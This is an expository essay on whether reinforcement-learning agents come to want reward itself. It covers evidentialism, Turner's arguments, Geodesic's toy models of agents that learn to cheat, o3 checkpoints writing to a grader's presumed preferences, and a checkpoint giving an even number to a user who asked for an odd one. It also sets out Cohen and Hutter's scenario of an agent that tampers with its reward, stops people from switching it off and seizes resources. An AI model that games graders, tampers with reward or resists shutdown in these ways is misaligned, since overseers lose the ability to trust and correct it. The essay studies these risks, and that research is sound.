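In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that standard theory treats reward as both the signal that updates the agent and what the agent tries to obtain, but that in people and animals these are two different things.

If reward is an inborn signal, such as the one sugar triggers, then people pursue science and love only to trigger it, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggers it directly. If reward means achieving goals such as proving a theorem, it is unclear how people learned those goals, since they would already have needed a goal to learn anything.

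De Font-Reaulx's solution, which he calls evidentialism, is that reward signals provide evidence about a quantity he calls basic value. The mind tries to estimate this quantity and obtain as much of it as it can. He compares this to vision, where the brain uses a signal in the retina to estimate how far away an object is. That estimate is about the object, not the retina. Similarly, a sweet taste produces a reward signal, and the resulting estimate is about how good it is to eat the food.

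Other information can also change the estimate. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. An agent that wanted basic value would gain nothing by pressing a button to produce the reward signal, because that would only create misleading evidence, like painting an optical illusion to make a room look larger.

De Font-Reaulx gives a sufficient condition for learning to succeed, which is that the signal is right on average about each step:

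$$\mathbb{E}[o \mid s,a,s'] = u(s,a,s')$$

Here $o$ is the signal, and $u$ is the basic value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and arriving in situation $s'$. If a learner keeps a separate estimate for every situation, its estimates then converge on the true long-run values. Suppose an apple has a basic value of 2 and produces signals of 1 and 3 equally often. The learner's estimate of the apple's value will settle at 2. But if a doughnut has a basic value of −1 and always produces a signal of 3, its estimate for the doughnut will settle at 3, however many doughnuts it eats. De Font-Reaulx gives a similar example, in which basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

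The same errors that mislead this learner give a reward-seeker its advantage. If a grader reverses 5% of its verdicts at random, the intended answer earns 0.95 on average and the other answer 0.05, so the rewards still rank the answers correctly. If the grader instead misgrades every question about 1900, the learner learns the wrong answers to those questions, and a reward-seeker can predict the grader's verdicts.

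De Font-Reaulx offers evidentialism as an account of natural agents, and it is doubtful that the account describes trained policies in general. The policy-gradient update uses a mistaken reward exactly as it uses a correct one, and it contains no separate estimate of what reward is evidence for. The learning rule also has the same form whether reward is the target or only noisy evidence of the target. Both interpretations can therefore fit the same training run, so convergence does not show what the agent wants.

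Some designs explicitly separate an agent's goal from the evidence it receives about that goal. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which de Font-Reaulx cites as a related approach, a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them in advance, and treats the person's behaviour as evidence of those preferences. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a design in which the agent never perceives reward directly but can estimate it by carrying out an experiment, which may have drawbacks. Agents like these have a reason not to tamper with the evidence, because their designers gave them a goal other than the evidence itself.

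A language model might also learn to treat its grades as evidence of what its developers want. It would then have a reason not to wirehead, according to De Font-Reaulx's argument. But training would first have to produce a desire to do what the developers want. Where the grader makes predictable errors, training updates favour a desire for the grade instead.

The table sets out what each analogy predicts about the motives that survive.

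| | Reward as fitness | Reward as pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart of the child's welfare | Reward | The intended outcome |
| Counterpart of the parent's pleasure | The intended outcome | Reward |
| What selects between motives | Training updates | Developers choosing which models to keep |
| Motive favoured if the grader errs predictably | Reward or a nearby target, if the agent predicts the errors well enough | The intended outcome, if developers detect the errors and the agent can't anticipate their checks |
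| Motive favoured if the grader never errs | Neither, given equal skill | Neither, given equal skill |

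## What the agent knows about reward during training

Natural selection can spread a desire only if some individuals already have it, which is why Sober and Wilson listed availability among their criteria. Similarly, training can strengthen a desire for reward only if the agent sometimes acts on it, however much reward doing so would earn.

Our ancestors could not have wanted inclusive fitness for its own sake without the concept of it, which McCullough and Pedersen trace to Hamilton's work of 1964. Quintin Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), thinks this is why people did not evolve to pursue genetic fitness, since evolution could not reward a pursuit that did not exist.

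Our ancestors also could not sense their own fitness. A mother could see whether her children were thriving, but she could not feel how many copies of her genes would exist in three generations. She did feel pleasure and pain, and she could want one and avoid the other without a theory of either. Natural selection could therefore produce a desire for pleasure long before it could produce a desire for fitness.

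Whether an artificial agent can desire reward depends on how its training uses reward. The reward may be a number that only the training program uses, the agent may receive that number as an observation, or the agent may see or infer what the grader rewards.

### A number that only the training program uses

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained a question and a label, either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". A correct answer earned a reward, which the training program used to update the model's weights, but the prompts contained no scores.

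A model in this position could learn either to want correct answers or to follow habits that produce them. *Physics of RL* describes an extreme case of the second, an agent that memorises a table of good actions for every training environment and never represents reward. Gemma is not a pure example, because its pretraining text very probably mentioned reinforcement learning. The trash robot is a better example if it starts with random weights and can't detect the button.

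An agent can even learn to tamper with its reward without having any concept of reward. A reader of *Physics of RL* describes a policy that interferes slightly with its reward by chance, is reinforced for it, and interferes more and more until it does so reliably. Like the robot that rolls to its button out of habit, that agent wouldn't be a reward-seeker.

### Reward as an observation

Some designers give the agent its reward as an input. In RL², a system that Yan Duan and colleagues described in 2016, a network with a memory receives the current situation, its last action and the reward for that action at each step. The memory lasts for several episodes of one task and resets when the task changes. This is a form of meta-learning, in which training produces an agent that can learn new tasks quickly. Training changes the weights slowly, over many tasks, while the network adapts to each task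 using only its memory. Language models can do something similar when the prompt lists their earlier attempts with the score for each, which is called in-context reinforcement learning.

Suppose each task has two levers, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that never does, and the agent gets ten pulls. The rewarding lever is chosen at random for each task. An agent that ignores its rewards will get 5 per task on average, even if it always pulls the left lever, because the left lever is the wrong one half of the time. An agent that stays with a lever that has given a reward and leaves one that hasn't will get 10 if its first pull is rewarded and 9 if it isn't, or 9.5 on average. Training therefore strongly favours attention to the reward input.

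In this setting, a desire for high readings is available early and useful from the start. The reading resembles pleasure because it arrives within the agent's "lifetime" and guides what the agent learns there, while the slow changes to the weights resemble natural selection. But the agent doesn't have to want high readings. It would earn just as much by following the rule "stay after a 1, switch after a 0", or by wanting to find the working lever and using the reading as evidence of which one works.

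The reading is also distinct from the reward that updates the weights. A third lever could show the agent a 1 but record a 0 for the training program. An agent that wants high readings would keep pulling it, and training would gradually weaken that desire. If the two numbers always agree, though, training can't favour wanting one over wanting the other.

### A grader the agent can work out

A language model may know a good deal about how it will be graded even if it never observes its reward. The tests may be in its working folder, and the instructions may list the criteria. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved during training. A user asked the model for a random odd number, but what looked like stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned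 that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

An agent can also learn about reward by reading. Højmark and colleagues tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model using the synthetic documents from OpenAI's test. The checkpoints often wrote code in the style these documents described as the grader's preference, and later checkpoints tended to do so more than earlier ones.

An agent that knows this much could learn to want several different things. When a reader asked what "reward" meant in *Physics of RL*, its author replied that a model might think about what the grader wants, what will update its weights, or which number a particular memory location holds. The essay does not distinguish between these. If the grader approved an answer but a bug recorded a zero, a model that wanted the grader's approval would already have it, while a model that wanted a high number in memory would have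 a reason to change the record. The author also thinks a reward-seeker might behave well outside training if it asked what a good grader would reward.

### The argument Turner withdrew

In 2022, Turner expected agents to form other values before they could think about reward. He argued in his second essay that reward-seeking probably has to begin early in reinforcement learning to become an agent's main goal, but that an agent at that stage doesn't know about reward, so it has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Turner thought people fitted this pattern, because they come to value their friends, happiness and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

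The human example supports the argument less than it seems to. Turner's own list includes happiness, and a hedonist would say that people value their friends and interests for the sake of happiness. A child who has never heard of dopamine can still want to feel good, because the child experiences the feeling. The trash robot suits the argument better because it doesn't observe its reward at all.

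Turner no longer endorses the argument, because language models already understand concepts such as "reward" and "reward optimization" when they begin reinforcement learning, so thoughts about reward could occur in the first episode. He explains that he had been most comfortable thinking about a robot whose trainer presses a "+1 reward" button, and didn't yet understand language models deeply. *Reward is not the optimization target* did include the caveat that pretraining would change an agent's initial computations in a way he had not tried to analyse.

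His reason for withdrawing the argument doesn't apply to an agent that starts from random weights and never observes its reward. For that agent, the claim that other values come first is still plausible.

### The stereotype of the reward-hungry AI

Turner also worries that pretraining could give a model the motive to seek reward, as well as the concept of reward, if the model imitates reward-seeking AIs described in its pretraining data. Researchers call the general problem self-fulfilling misalignment.

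If a model preferred reward to completing its tasks, it would be hard to tell whether reinforcement learning or the stereotype was responsible. Turner wrote two forecasting questions to separate these explanations. The first is whether anyone will publish a case in which ordinary reinforcement learning produces a system that interferes with its reward signal and, across diverse tasks, chooses more reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time. The second is whether there will be evidence that the stereotype wasn't the cause, such as the same result in a model that had never read about AI.

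An experiment of that kind looks feasible. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues trained a language model from scratch, applied reinforcement learning to copies saved partway through pretraining, and found that it was effective very early. On harder problems, the choice of pretraining data had a larger effect than model size on how well reinforcement learning worked. They studied reasoning ability, not motives, but a similar experiment could leave all text about AI out of the pretraining data and look for reward-seeking at the end.

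A related experiment gives some reason to doubt that stories about AI have a lasting effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well and another on 230,000 about AIs that choose to behave badly. The third skipped this stage. All three then had reasoning training, including reinforcement learning, on tasks such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

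On multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the documents, the copies' scores differed in the expected order. In more varied conversations, the two copies that had read the documents scored about the same on most tests, and on one test the copy that had read about bad behaviour did better. When the copies worked as agents, their three average scores did not differ significantly.

However, the documents covered misbehaviour such as deception and power-seeking, not reward-seeking in particular. Training may remove a tendency to lie to supervisors, learned from stories, more easily than a tendency to seek high scores, because reinforcement learning rewards seeking high scores. OpenAI's result is therefore evidence against stories having a large effect by themselves, but a story could still give a model the idea of seeking reward, which training then strengthens.

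### From knowing about reward to wanting it

A model can know how it is rewarded without wanting reward, just as someone can know exactly how a slot machine pays out without wanting to play. Turner makes a similar point about an analogy between models that exploit their graders and people who do something for money. The people already want money, whereas a model is at first updated by reward without yet wanting it. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model might reason about its graders and then ignore their preferences, or even act against them.

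Human evolution offers a test of how much having a concept helps to produce a desire. *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related "Prosaic" Approaches Could be Used* argues that evolution had no "knob" for valuing genetic fitness, whereas language models have some understanding of kindness that training could turn up. A reader objected that early humans could count their grandchildren and compare totals with their neighbours. That number is a very good guide to fitness, yet evolution didn't make people want as many grandchildren as possible. The reader preferred the idea of two grandchildren to a hundred, and was motivated far more by comfort, curiosity and status.

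The essay's author replied that selection can turn a concept into a motive only under four conditions. People must sometimes want the thing and plan for it, they must carry out the plans, the plans must succeed, and the genome must be able to make all this more or less likely. Counting grandchildren may have met the first condition but not the next two.

The same conditions apply to reward. Thoughts about reward must occur during training, they must change what the agent does, and the changed actions must earn more. The update must also be able to reach whatever produces the thoughts. If a single weight $\theta$ controls how often the agent thinks about reward, and its episodes are otherwise alike, the robot's update rule gives an average change of

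$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] = \eta\,p\,(1-p)\,d\,g$$

per episode. Here $p$ is the share of episodes in which the agent thinks about reward, $d$ is the share of those in which the thought changes its answer, and $g$ is the average extra reward for a changed answer. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, the agent thinks about reward in 2% of episodes, half of those thoughts change its answer, and a changed answer earns 0.1 more. The average change is about 0.0005. If it thought about reward in 20% of episodes, the change would be about eight times as large. And if the thoughts never altered an answer, or the altered answers earned nothing extra, the average change would be zero.

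Pretraining mainly affects $p$. A model that has read about reward can think about it from the beginning, but it may mention its score and then write the code it would have written anyway. If the grader makes no mistakes, the model may also have no extra reward to gain.

Developers could raise $p$ deliberately. Turner suggests telling a model to complete tasks in order to maximise its reward, then training it on the results without that instruction. *Thoughts About how RLHF* proposes the same method for a better purpose, having the model play a kind and helpful character while it produces the answers that training will strengthen. Both ideas assume that training strengthens the motive behind an answer as well as the answer. Policy gradients do this roughly at best.

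### What the starting point decides

Gemma's training shows that much can depend on what a model has already learned. Before reinforcement learning, Barzdukas and colleagues trained Gemma on example answers from two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. Gemma learned to answer as each character about half the time.

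The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, without rewarding either name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the questions differed only in their labels. When the researchers trained it on questions labelled B instead, it came to answer as Bob. In both cases, reinforcement learning mostly selected between characters the model had learned in earlier training.

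Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse an idealised agent that mixes several fixed policies. If $w_i$ is the share of policy $i$, $r_i$ is its expected reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward of the mixture, then training changes the shares according to

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i-\bar r), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

where $\eta_i$ is the adjustable number behind each share. They prove that every policy that earns less than the best eventually disappears. Among policies that tie for best, one that starts ahead keeps increasing its lead, because training strengthens each in proportion to how often the agent uses it.

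Suppose an agent starts by failing in 90% of episodes, succeeding in 8% because it cares about the task, and succeeding in 2% by thinking about reward. By the time it succeeds in 99% of episodes, it does so by caring about the task in about 98% of episodes and by thinking about reward in about 1%. If the starting shares were reversed, thinking about reward would reach 98% instead. A desire for reward can therefore become dominant without producing more reward than the alternatives if pretraining makes it more common at the start, but it can also lose out to an equally rewarded motive that starts out more common.

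Geodesic Research, which looks for starting points whose good tendencies survive the rest of training, has also studied what happens when cheating earns more than honest work. In its toy model, an agent can solve only 80% of its tasks properly, so honest attempts earn 0.8 on average, while cheating always earns 1. If the agent is equally likely to try either at first, it learns to cheat. If cheating is rare enough at first, the agent learns to do the tasks properly, but it switches to cheating if training lasts long enough. When each update uses only a few episodes, some of these agents happen to cheat early and learn to cheat without first learning the honest solution.

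This weakens Turner's premise that reward-seeking has to begin early to become an agent's main goal. Starting late is a serious disadvantage if reward-seeking brings no more reward than the values that formed first. But when it brings more, as it can with a predictably faulty grader, it can still become the main goal later, unless training ends first or the agent protects its existing values.

Geodesic cautions that its toy models don't prove that language models learn this way, but these toy models do show how little we might learn from a training record. In one version, an aligned motive and a misaligned one lead to the same behaviour during training but different behaviour in new situations. The agent's success rate rose along the same curve whichever motive was more common at the start.

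## Agents that plan by predicting reward

Geodesic's toy agents learn to cheat only by trying it, and Turner's robot would learn to press its reward button only by pressing it. An agent that plans can use its model of the world to compare actions it has never taken. Whether such an agent presses the button depends on how it scores the futures it predicts.

### A button the robot has never pressed

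Suppose the trash robot can plan. During training, the engineer pressed the button once for each room the robot cleaned, and each press gave a reward of 1. The robot has never touched the button, but it has seen the engineer press it and knows that its own arm can reach it. In the time it takes to clean a room for a reward of 1, the robot could press the button ten times for a reward of 10.

The robot might score plans by values it has learned from experience. Its model predicts the result of each plan, and a second component, the value function, estimates how much reward such results bring. *Reward Function Design* points out that such a planner generally uses the learned value function when deciding, not the true reward, and that the two differ in unfamiliar situations. In training, every reward came with a clean room. If the value function assigns value only to clean rooms, cleaning scores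 1, pressing scores 0, and the robot cleans.

But clean rooms and button presses always occurred together, so a value function that gave $w$ to each press and $1-w$ to each clean room would fit the robot's experience just as well. Cleaning would still score 1, because it produces a clean room and leads the engineer to press once. Pressing would score $10w$, so the robot would choose the button if $w$ were greater than 0.1.

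Another kind of robot predicts the reward number itself and chooses the plan with the highest predicted total. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, by Marcus Hutter, describes the purest form of this design, an agent that aims to maximise the sum of its future rewards. If the robot's model includes the wire from the button to the training program, it predicts a reward of 10 for pressing the button, so it presses it. The robot can choose this plan even if it isn't sure the plan will work. If it assigns a probability $q$ to pressing producing this reward, the expected reward is $10q$, which is more than 1 whenever $q$ is above 10%. If its model leaves out the wire, it may predict no reward for pressing and clean the room instead.

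A third robot scores the predicted state of the room, with 1 for clean and 0 for dirty. It cleans even if it is certain that pressing would bring a reward of 10. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) discusses a similar contrast. The delusion box is an imaginary device that lets an agent increase the reward it observes, and Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that reinforcement learning agents will choose to use it. An agent that scores its best estimate of the world would gain nothing from the box.

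| How the robot scores a plan | Cleaning | Pressing | Choice | After an accidental spell at the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned values, all attached to clean rooms | 1 | 0 | Cleans | May start pressing |
| Predicted reward number | 1 | 10 | Presses | Presses |
| Predicted state of the room | 1 | 0 | Cleans | Cleans |

The robot with learned values could change quickly. If each experience closes a fifth of the gap between predicted and actual reward, one accidental spell of ten presses raises the value it assigns to pressing from 0 to 2, and the robot chooses the button next time.

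The third design looks safest, but it is hard to build because someone has to find the part of the robot's model that represents a clean room and attach the score to it. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, expects a learned model to be a big mess of unlabelled items that refer to each other. Training by reward is attractive partly because nobody has to find anything in the model.

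### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that the training data can't ensure that a planner trained to maximise reward will associate reward with the state of the world, as its designers might hope. Cohen explains the argument in an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

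He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box is never wrong, so the argument doesn't depend on a faulty grader. Two hypotheses still fit everything the agent has experienced. Its reward may be the number on the box or the number in the camera's image.

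The agent can test whether reward follows the number on the box or the number the camera sees by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent will conclude that reward follows the camera. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera sees. People would switch off an agent they caught doing this, so Cohen thinks it would first need enough power to stop them. It would then use whatever resources it could get to protect the camera, since even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing future reward would be worthwhile. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

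The argument rests on six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
- It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and it understands the value of information.
- It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis that reward follows the world.
- Experiments cost little compared with what the agent could gain from them.
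- Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including people, if winning is possible.

An example with invented numbers shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the box shows 0.6 on an average day, and the agent could get 1 a day by showing the camera a piece of paper if reward depends on what the camera sees. The agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it does, and has 1,000 days left. The expected gain from finding out is about 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4, while the experiment would lose the agent a day's reward, 0.6, so it runs the experiment. It wouldn't do so with only five days left, when the expected gain would be 0.02, or with 1,000 days left if it thought the chance was one in a billion.

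Cohen thinks a chess program is in this last position. The hypothesis that the program gets reward for winning is far simpler than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates the game, and it would be hard to test which is true by making chess moves. Agents that care only about their next few rewards fail the fourth assumption, and Cohen recommends building them. In one of his proposals, an agent and its human operator work in a sealed room, and the agent cares only about the reward it gets before the operator leaves.

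One of the podcast's hosts suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards didn't count. Cohen replied that the agent could amend its hypothesis, so that reward is the number the camera sees unless someone has cancelled it. The amended hypothesis is a little more complicated, and he would like researchers to study whether enough such complications could make an agent dismiss the hypothesis.

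No known system meets all six assumptions. The policy-gradient algorithms that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists for language models, such as PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE, don't require the model to predict its reward or plan to get more of it. After training, there is often no reward to predict, and Cohen notes that people using ChatGPT couldn't enter rewards as they went along. Language models partly meet the first assumption, since they sometimes work out what a grader will reward, as the checkpoint did when it gave an even number to a user who had asked for an odd one. But nobody has shown that a language model could take lasting control of its reward against human opposition.

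Some proposed systems would come closer. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal to connect agents to the world and have each optimise a real-world signal, such as profit, exam results or energy consumption. The agent would receive this signal through instruments and records, much as it receives the number on the box through a camera.

### What the experiment leaves open

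The argument also works only if the agent wants reward, whatever reward turns out to be. A robot that wants clean rooms could do the experiment with the paper, learn that its reward depends on the camera, and go back to cleaning. Cohen's definition of reinforcement learning includes choosing actions to maximise reward, so the argument is about agents that already do this. Turner doubts that training produces such agents.

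Cohen has two replies. First, an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another must learn what counts as success while it plays. It can learn this only from observations, such as the score, and it can interfere with any observation. Second, he finds it hard to believe that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

The first reply shows that such an agent has to use the score, but the agent might use it only as evidence. If it takes a high score as a sign that it has rescued the princess, it has no reason to fake the score, as de Font-Reaulx's evidentialism would also predict. Cohen would answer that only an enormous bias could make an agent so sure of what the score stands for. That may be right for an agent with broad experience of how computers keep score, but a robot that has only cleaned rooms could easily have such a bias.

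The second reply is strongest when an agent has to investigate to learn what earns reward. It is weaker for language models, because their instructions usually describe the task. A model that tries very hard to do that task can get a lot of reward without thinking about reward.

Cohen also responds to the point that natural selection didn't produce people who want genetic fitness. He says evolution is slow and is still shaping humans. It also selects only on lives that people actually live, so it couldn't prepare anyone for sperm banks before they existed. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could generate imaginary situations that include sperm banks and train the agent on those as well.

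Training on simulated experience is a more serious problem for Turner than the slowness of evolution. A robot trained partly in simulation could receive simulated reward for simulated presses, and so learn to press a button it had never touched. Keeping the real button out of reach would no longer prevent the robot from learning to press it.

### AlphaZero and the dispute over planners

In a 2023 note, Turner restricts his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, although he expects he would reach similar conclusions about model-based ones. He accepts that Hutter's ideal agent would pursue reward but doesn't think real training leads towards such an agent. For him, the key factor is probably how much of its computation an agent uses to search through options when it makes a choice.

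Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, objects that this restriction leaves out planners such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero's neural network estimates the chance of winning from any position, and its search procedure looks ahead through possible moves. Suppose the network gives a 70% chance of winning after capturing a bishop and 40% after giving up a rook. The search follows both moves further and finds that the capture loses by force and the sacrifice wins by force, so AlphaZero gives up the rook.

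Branwen argues that with enough search, every line of play reaches the end of the game, where the true result replaces the network's estimate. He therefore regards the network as a store of shortcuts for a system that optimises only reward. As evidence, he points out that Go programs of this type play safe when they are ahead. Such a program chooses a 95% chance of winning by one point over an 85% chance of winning by twenty, because its reward depends only on who wins.

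Turner replies that the search relies on the network's learned estimates, and that the whole system may aim at something that accompanied reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would agree with Branwen if the system chose its actions mainly by searching over the reward signal directly.

Branwen's argument about captured pieces is stronger, since a deep enough search would correct any preference for them. But in AlphaZero's model, winning the game is the only way to get the reward for a win, so no amount of search could reveal whether AlphaZero is aiming at the win or at the reward. AlphaZero shows that planning can make an agent very good at getting reward, but not what a planner would do if it could get the reward without winning.

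A March 2026 comment on *Physics of RL* separates the question of whether an agent plans with foresight from the question of whether it treats the process that produces its reward as fixed or as part of the world that it can change. The table applies both questions to an AI health coach whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

| | Treats the reward process as fixed | Treats the reward process as something to change |
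|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Plans to force the user to exercise for ever and to stop anyone from intervening | Plans to seize control of its reward signal and set it as high as possible |
| No foresight | Pressures the user a little by chance, earns more reward, and gradually becomes coercive | Interferes with its reward a little by chance, and gradually learns to do so reliably |

AlphaZero has foresight and treats reward as fixed. A robot that predicts the reward number moves to the right-hand column once its model includes the button. But a planner can seek reward and still treat the reward process as fixed. For example, a coding agent might add a special case for the year 1900 because it expects a higher score, without ever considering editing the score itself. A planner can also be dangerous without seeking to wirehead, like the coercive health coach in the left-hand column.

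Branwen also objects that model-free training can produce an agent that plans. He compares two networks that choose between two levers. One has no inputs and has learned to pull the left lever. If someone swaps the levers after training, it keeps pulling the left one. The other, like RL², receives a history of its rewards. After a swap, it fails perhaps five times and then changes levers, even though its weights no longer change.

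A careful statistician would need about five failures in a row to conclude that a swap was more likely than not. Suppose the good lever gives a reward on three quarters of pulls and the bad one on a quarter, and the agent starts out believing there is a 1% chance that someone has swapped them. Each failure is three times as likely if there has been a swap, so the odds of a swap rise from 1 to 99 at the start to 81 to 99 after four failures and 243 to 99 after five.

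The update rule that trained this network contains no model of the levers, but the network behaves as if it had one. "Model-free" describes the training algorithm, and the trained policy may work differently. A language model trained with a policy gradient could list several answers in its reasoning, predict how the grader would score each, and choose the one with the highest predicted score. Turner's restriction therefore doesn't exclude planners from the systems he was writing about. As with RL², the second network might only be using its rewards as evidence of which lever works, though Branwen describes it as optimising reward.

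### Why most people don't live for reward

People plan, and their brains have reward signals. Yet most say they would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give them a lifetime of wonderful simulated experiences. Byrnes explains this by comparing the human brain to a planner with learned values.

He imagines an agent who starts life with no desires and has a demon in her head. The demon can see her reward signal but understands nothing about the world. Whenever something turns out better or worse than she expected, it adjusts her desire for whatever she was thinking about. The demon represents the learning rule, and her desires represent the value function. The agent and the demon together form a system that maximises reward, but the agent herself may plan to get food, make friends or avoid stubbing her toe.

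She could also come to desire the reward signal if she happened to be thinking about it when an unexpected reward arrived. Byrnes says how likely this is depends partly on timing. If credit goes mainly to thoughts that came slightly before the surprise, the reward signal itself comes too late to get much. He also suggests, with less confidence, that the brain may give credit more readily to simple sensory cues than to abstract ideas.

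The third he calls "finders keepers". A child learns that candy predicts certain rewards. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same rewards, but by then the rewards no longer surprise her, so the demon has nothing to correct. In a simple version of such learning, the value $w$ of each thing she is thinking about changes by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - V)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $r$ is the reward and $V$ is the total value she expected. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a reward of 1, the value of candy reaches about 0.97 after five pieces. If she then begins to think about brain signals as well, the two ideas share the remaining 0.03, and brain signals end up with a value of less than 0.02. Had she thought about both from the first piece, each would have ended up with 0.5.

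This difference determines what the robot choosing between the room and the button does, because it presses the button if presses hold more than a tenth of the value. A robot that learned about clean rooms first would clean, and one that thought about both from the beginning would press. Language models know about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so they may not get the protection that children do. A grader that makes predictable mistakes would weaken the protection further, because its rewards would keep surprising an agent that thought only about the task, and the idea of the grader could gain value with each surprise.

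Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, in which an agent wants more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. He thinks almost all people have at most the weak drive. He says a robot whose owner rewards it by remote control might or might not want to grab the remote. But he expects such a planner to sabotage the demon by default, since the demon could edit away the things the planner cares about. He wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if his brain made him stop loving his children.

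His account also covers cases where desires change without new experience. The brain may learn to predict that a plan will lead to eating salt, and older regions such as the hypothalamus may then set the value of that outcome according to the body's state. This would explain why salt-starved rats ran to a stick they had learned to dread. Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?* treats such shifts in value as an open challenge for reinforcement learning as a theory of animal behaviour, and discusses theories in which animals track both their current internal state and the one they want.

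A researcher who had studied dopamine and human decisions took the opposite view in an online discussion of Turner's essay. He thinks that people optimise for reward but do it badly, and that capable artificial planners will do it more strictly unless their designers take great care to prevent it. On this view, people refuse the experience machine because they can't add up its benefits. Suppose entering the machine would make each of 1,000 days better by 1, but leaving one's family would cause grief worth −100. The total is +900, but someone who imagines one good day and the grief, then averages the two, gets about −50 and refuses.

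This explanation works only if people are badly estimating their future reward. If they are instead estimating how well things will go for their families, better estimates will help them look after their families. Similarly, a more capable robot is more likely to discover the button if it predicts the reward number, but will clean better if it scores the state of the room. Another participant in the discussion objected that many very rational people give up reward for what they hold most dear. He added that a hedonist who plans decades ahead has to make sacrifices for a distant future self, which already requires being able to care about something besides present pleasure.

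People may also be a poor guide to artificial planners because natural selection has had a long time to discourage wireheading. *How likely is wireheading* points out that drug addicts who care more about their next hit than about food or sex are less likely to pass on their genes. The essay tentatively suggests that wireheading may be fairly rare even among newly created minds that have not gone through such selection. If selection is the main reason people avoid living for reward, though, they have inherited a resistance that a new artificial planner would lack.

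## How finely each process selects

If natural selection gave people a resistance to living for reward, some genes must affect what people come to want. It isn't obvious how they could, because a genome only builds a brain, which then has to learn what a child is and needs. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, directly changes the weights that produce the behaviour. The two processes also differ in how often they get feedback and how varied the tasks are, and each difference could affect which motive prevails.

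### Whether genes can make a parent love her child

Sober and Wilson assumed that a desire for a child's welfare was available to natural selection. Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) gives a reason to doubt this. He imagines an engineer who wants to build an AI that values trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of a tree, but before training nobody knows which part of the network will hold it, or in what form. The engineer therefore can't write a program in advance that counts the trees the AI believes exist.

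Turner thinks a genome is in the same position. A person's model of the world is probably in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the cortex probably starts out with random connections. If so, genes can't specify a circuit that responds whenever someone thinks about death, because no one place in the brain is sure to represent death. But they can attach a circuit to cells whose position is predictable. For example, they could wire a detector for cute faces to nerve cells in the retina and have it trigger reward. Turner says genes also can't detect thoughts about one's family or about manipulating one's own reward (wireheading). If he is right, natural selection couldn't directly install either a love of children or an aversion to wireheading.

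In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, a critique of Turner's wider theory from behaviour genetics, one reader guesses that inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of informal code to describe, and that everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. This is a good reason to think that people learn most of their desires, but a weaker reason to think that they learn all of them, since a desire for one's child's welfare would be only one of those desires and could still be inborn.

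Turner cites people born blind as evidence against the idea that concepts develop in roughly the same relative place in everyone, where genes could locate them. He argues that blind people's brains are organised very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it, yet blind people care about others. He first put the chance that genes can access several interesting kinds of thought at about 4%. A conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo led him to raise his estimate to 8%, and he later lowered it to 3%.

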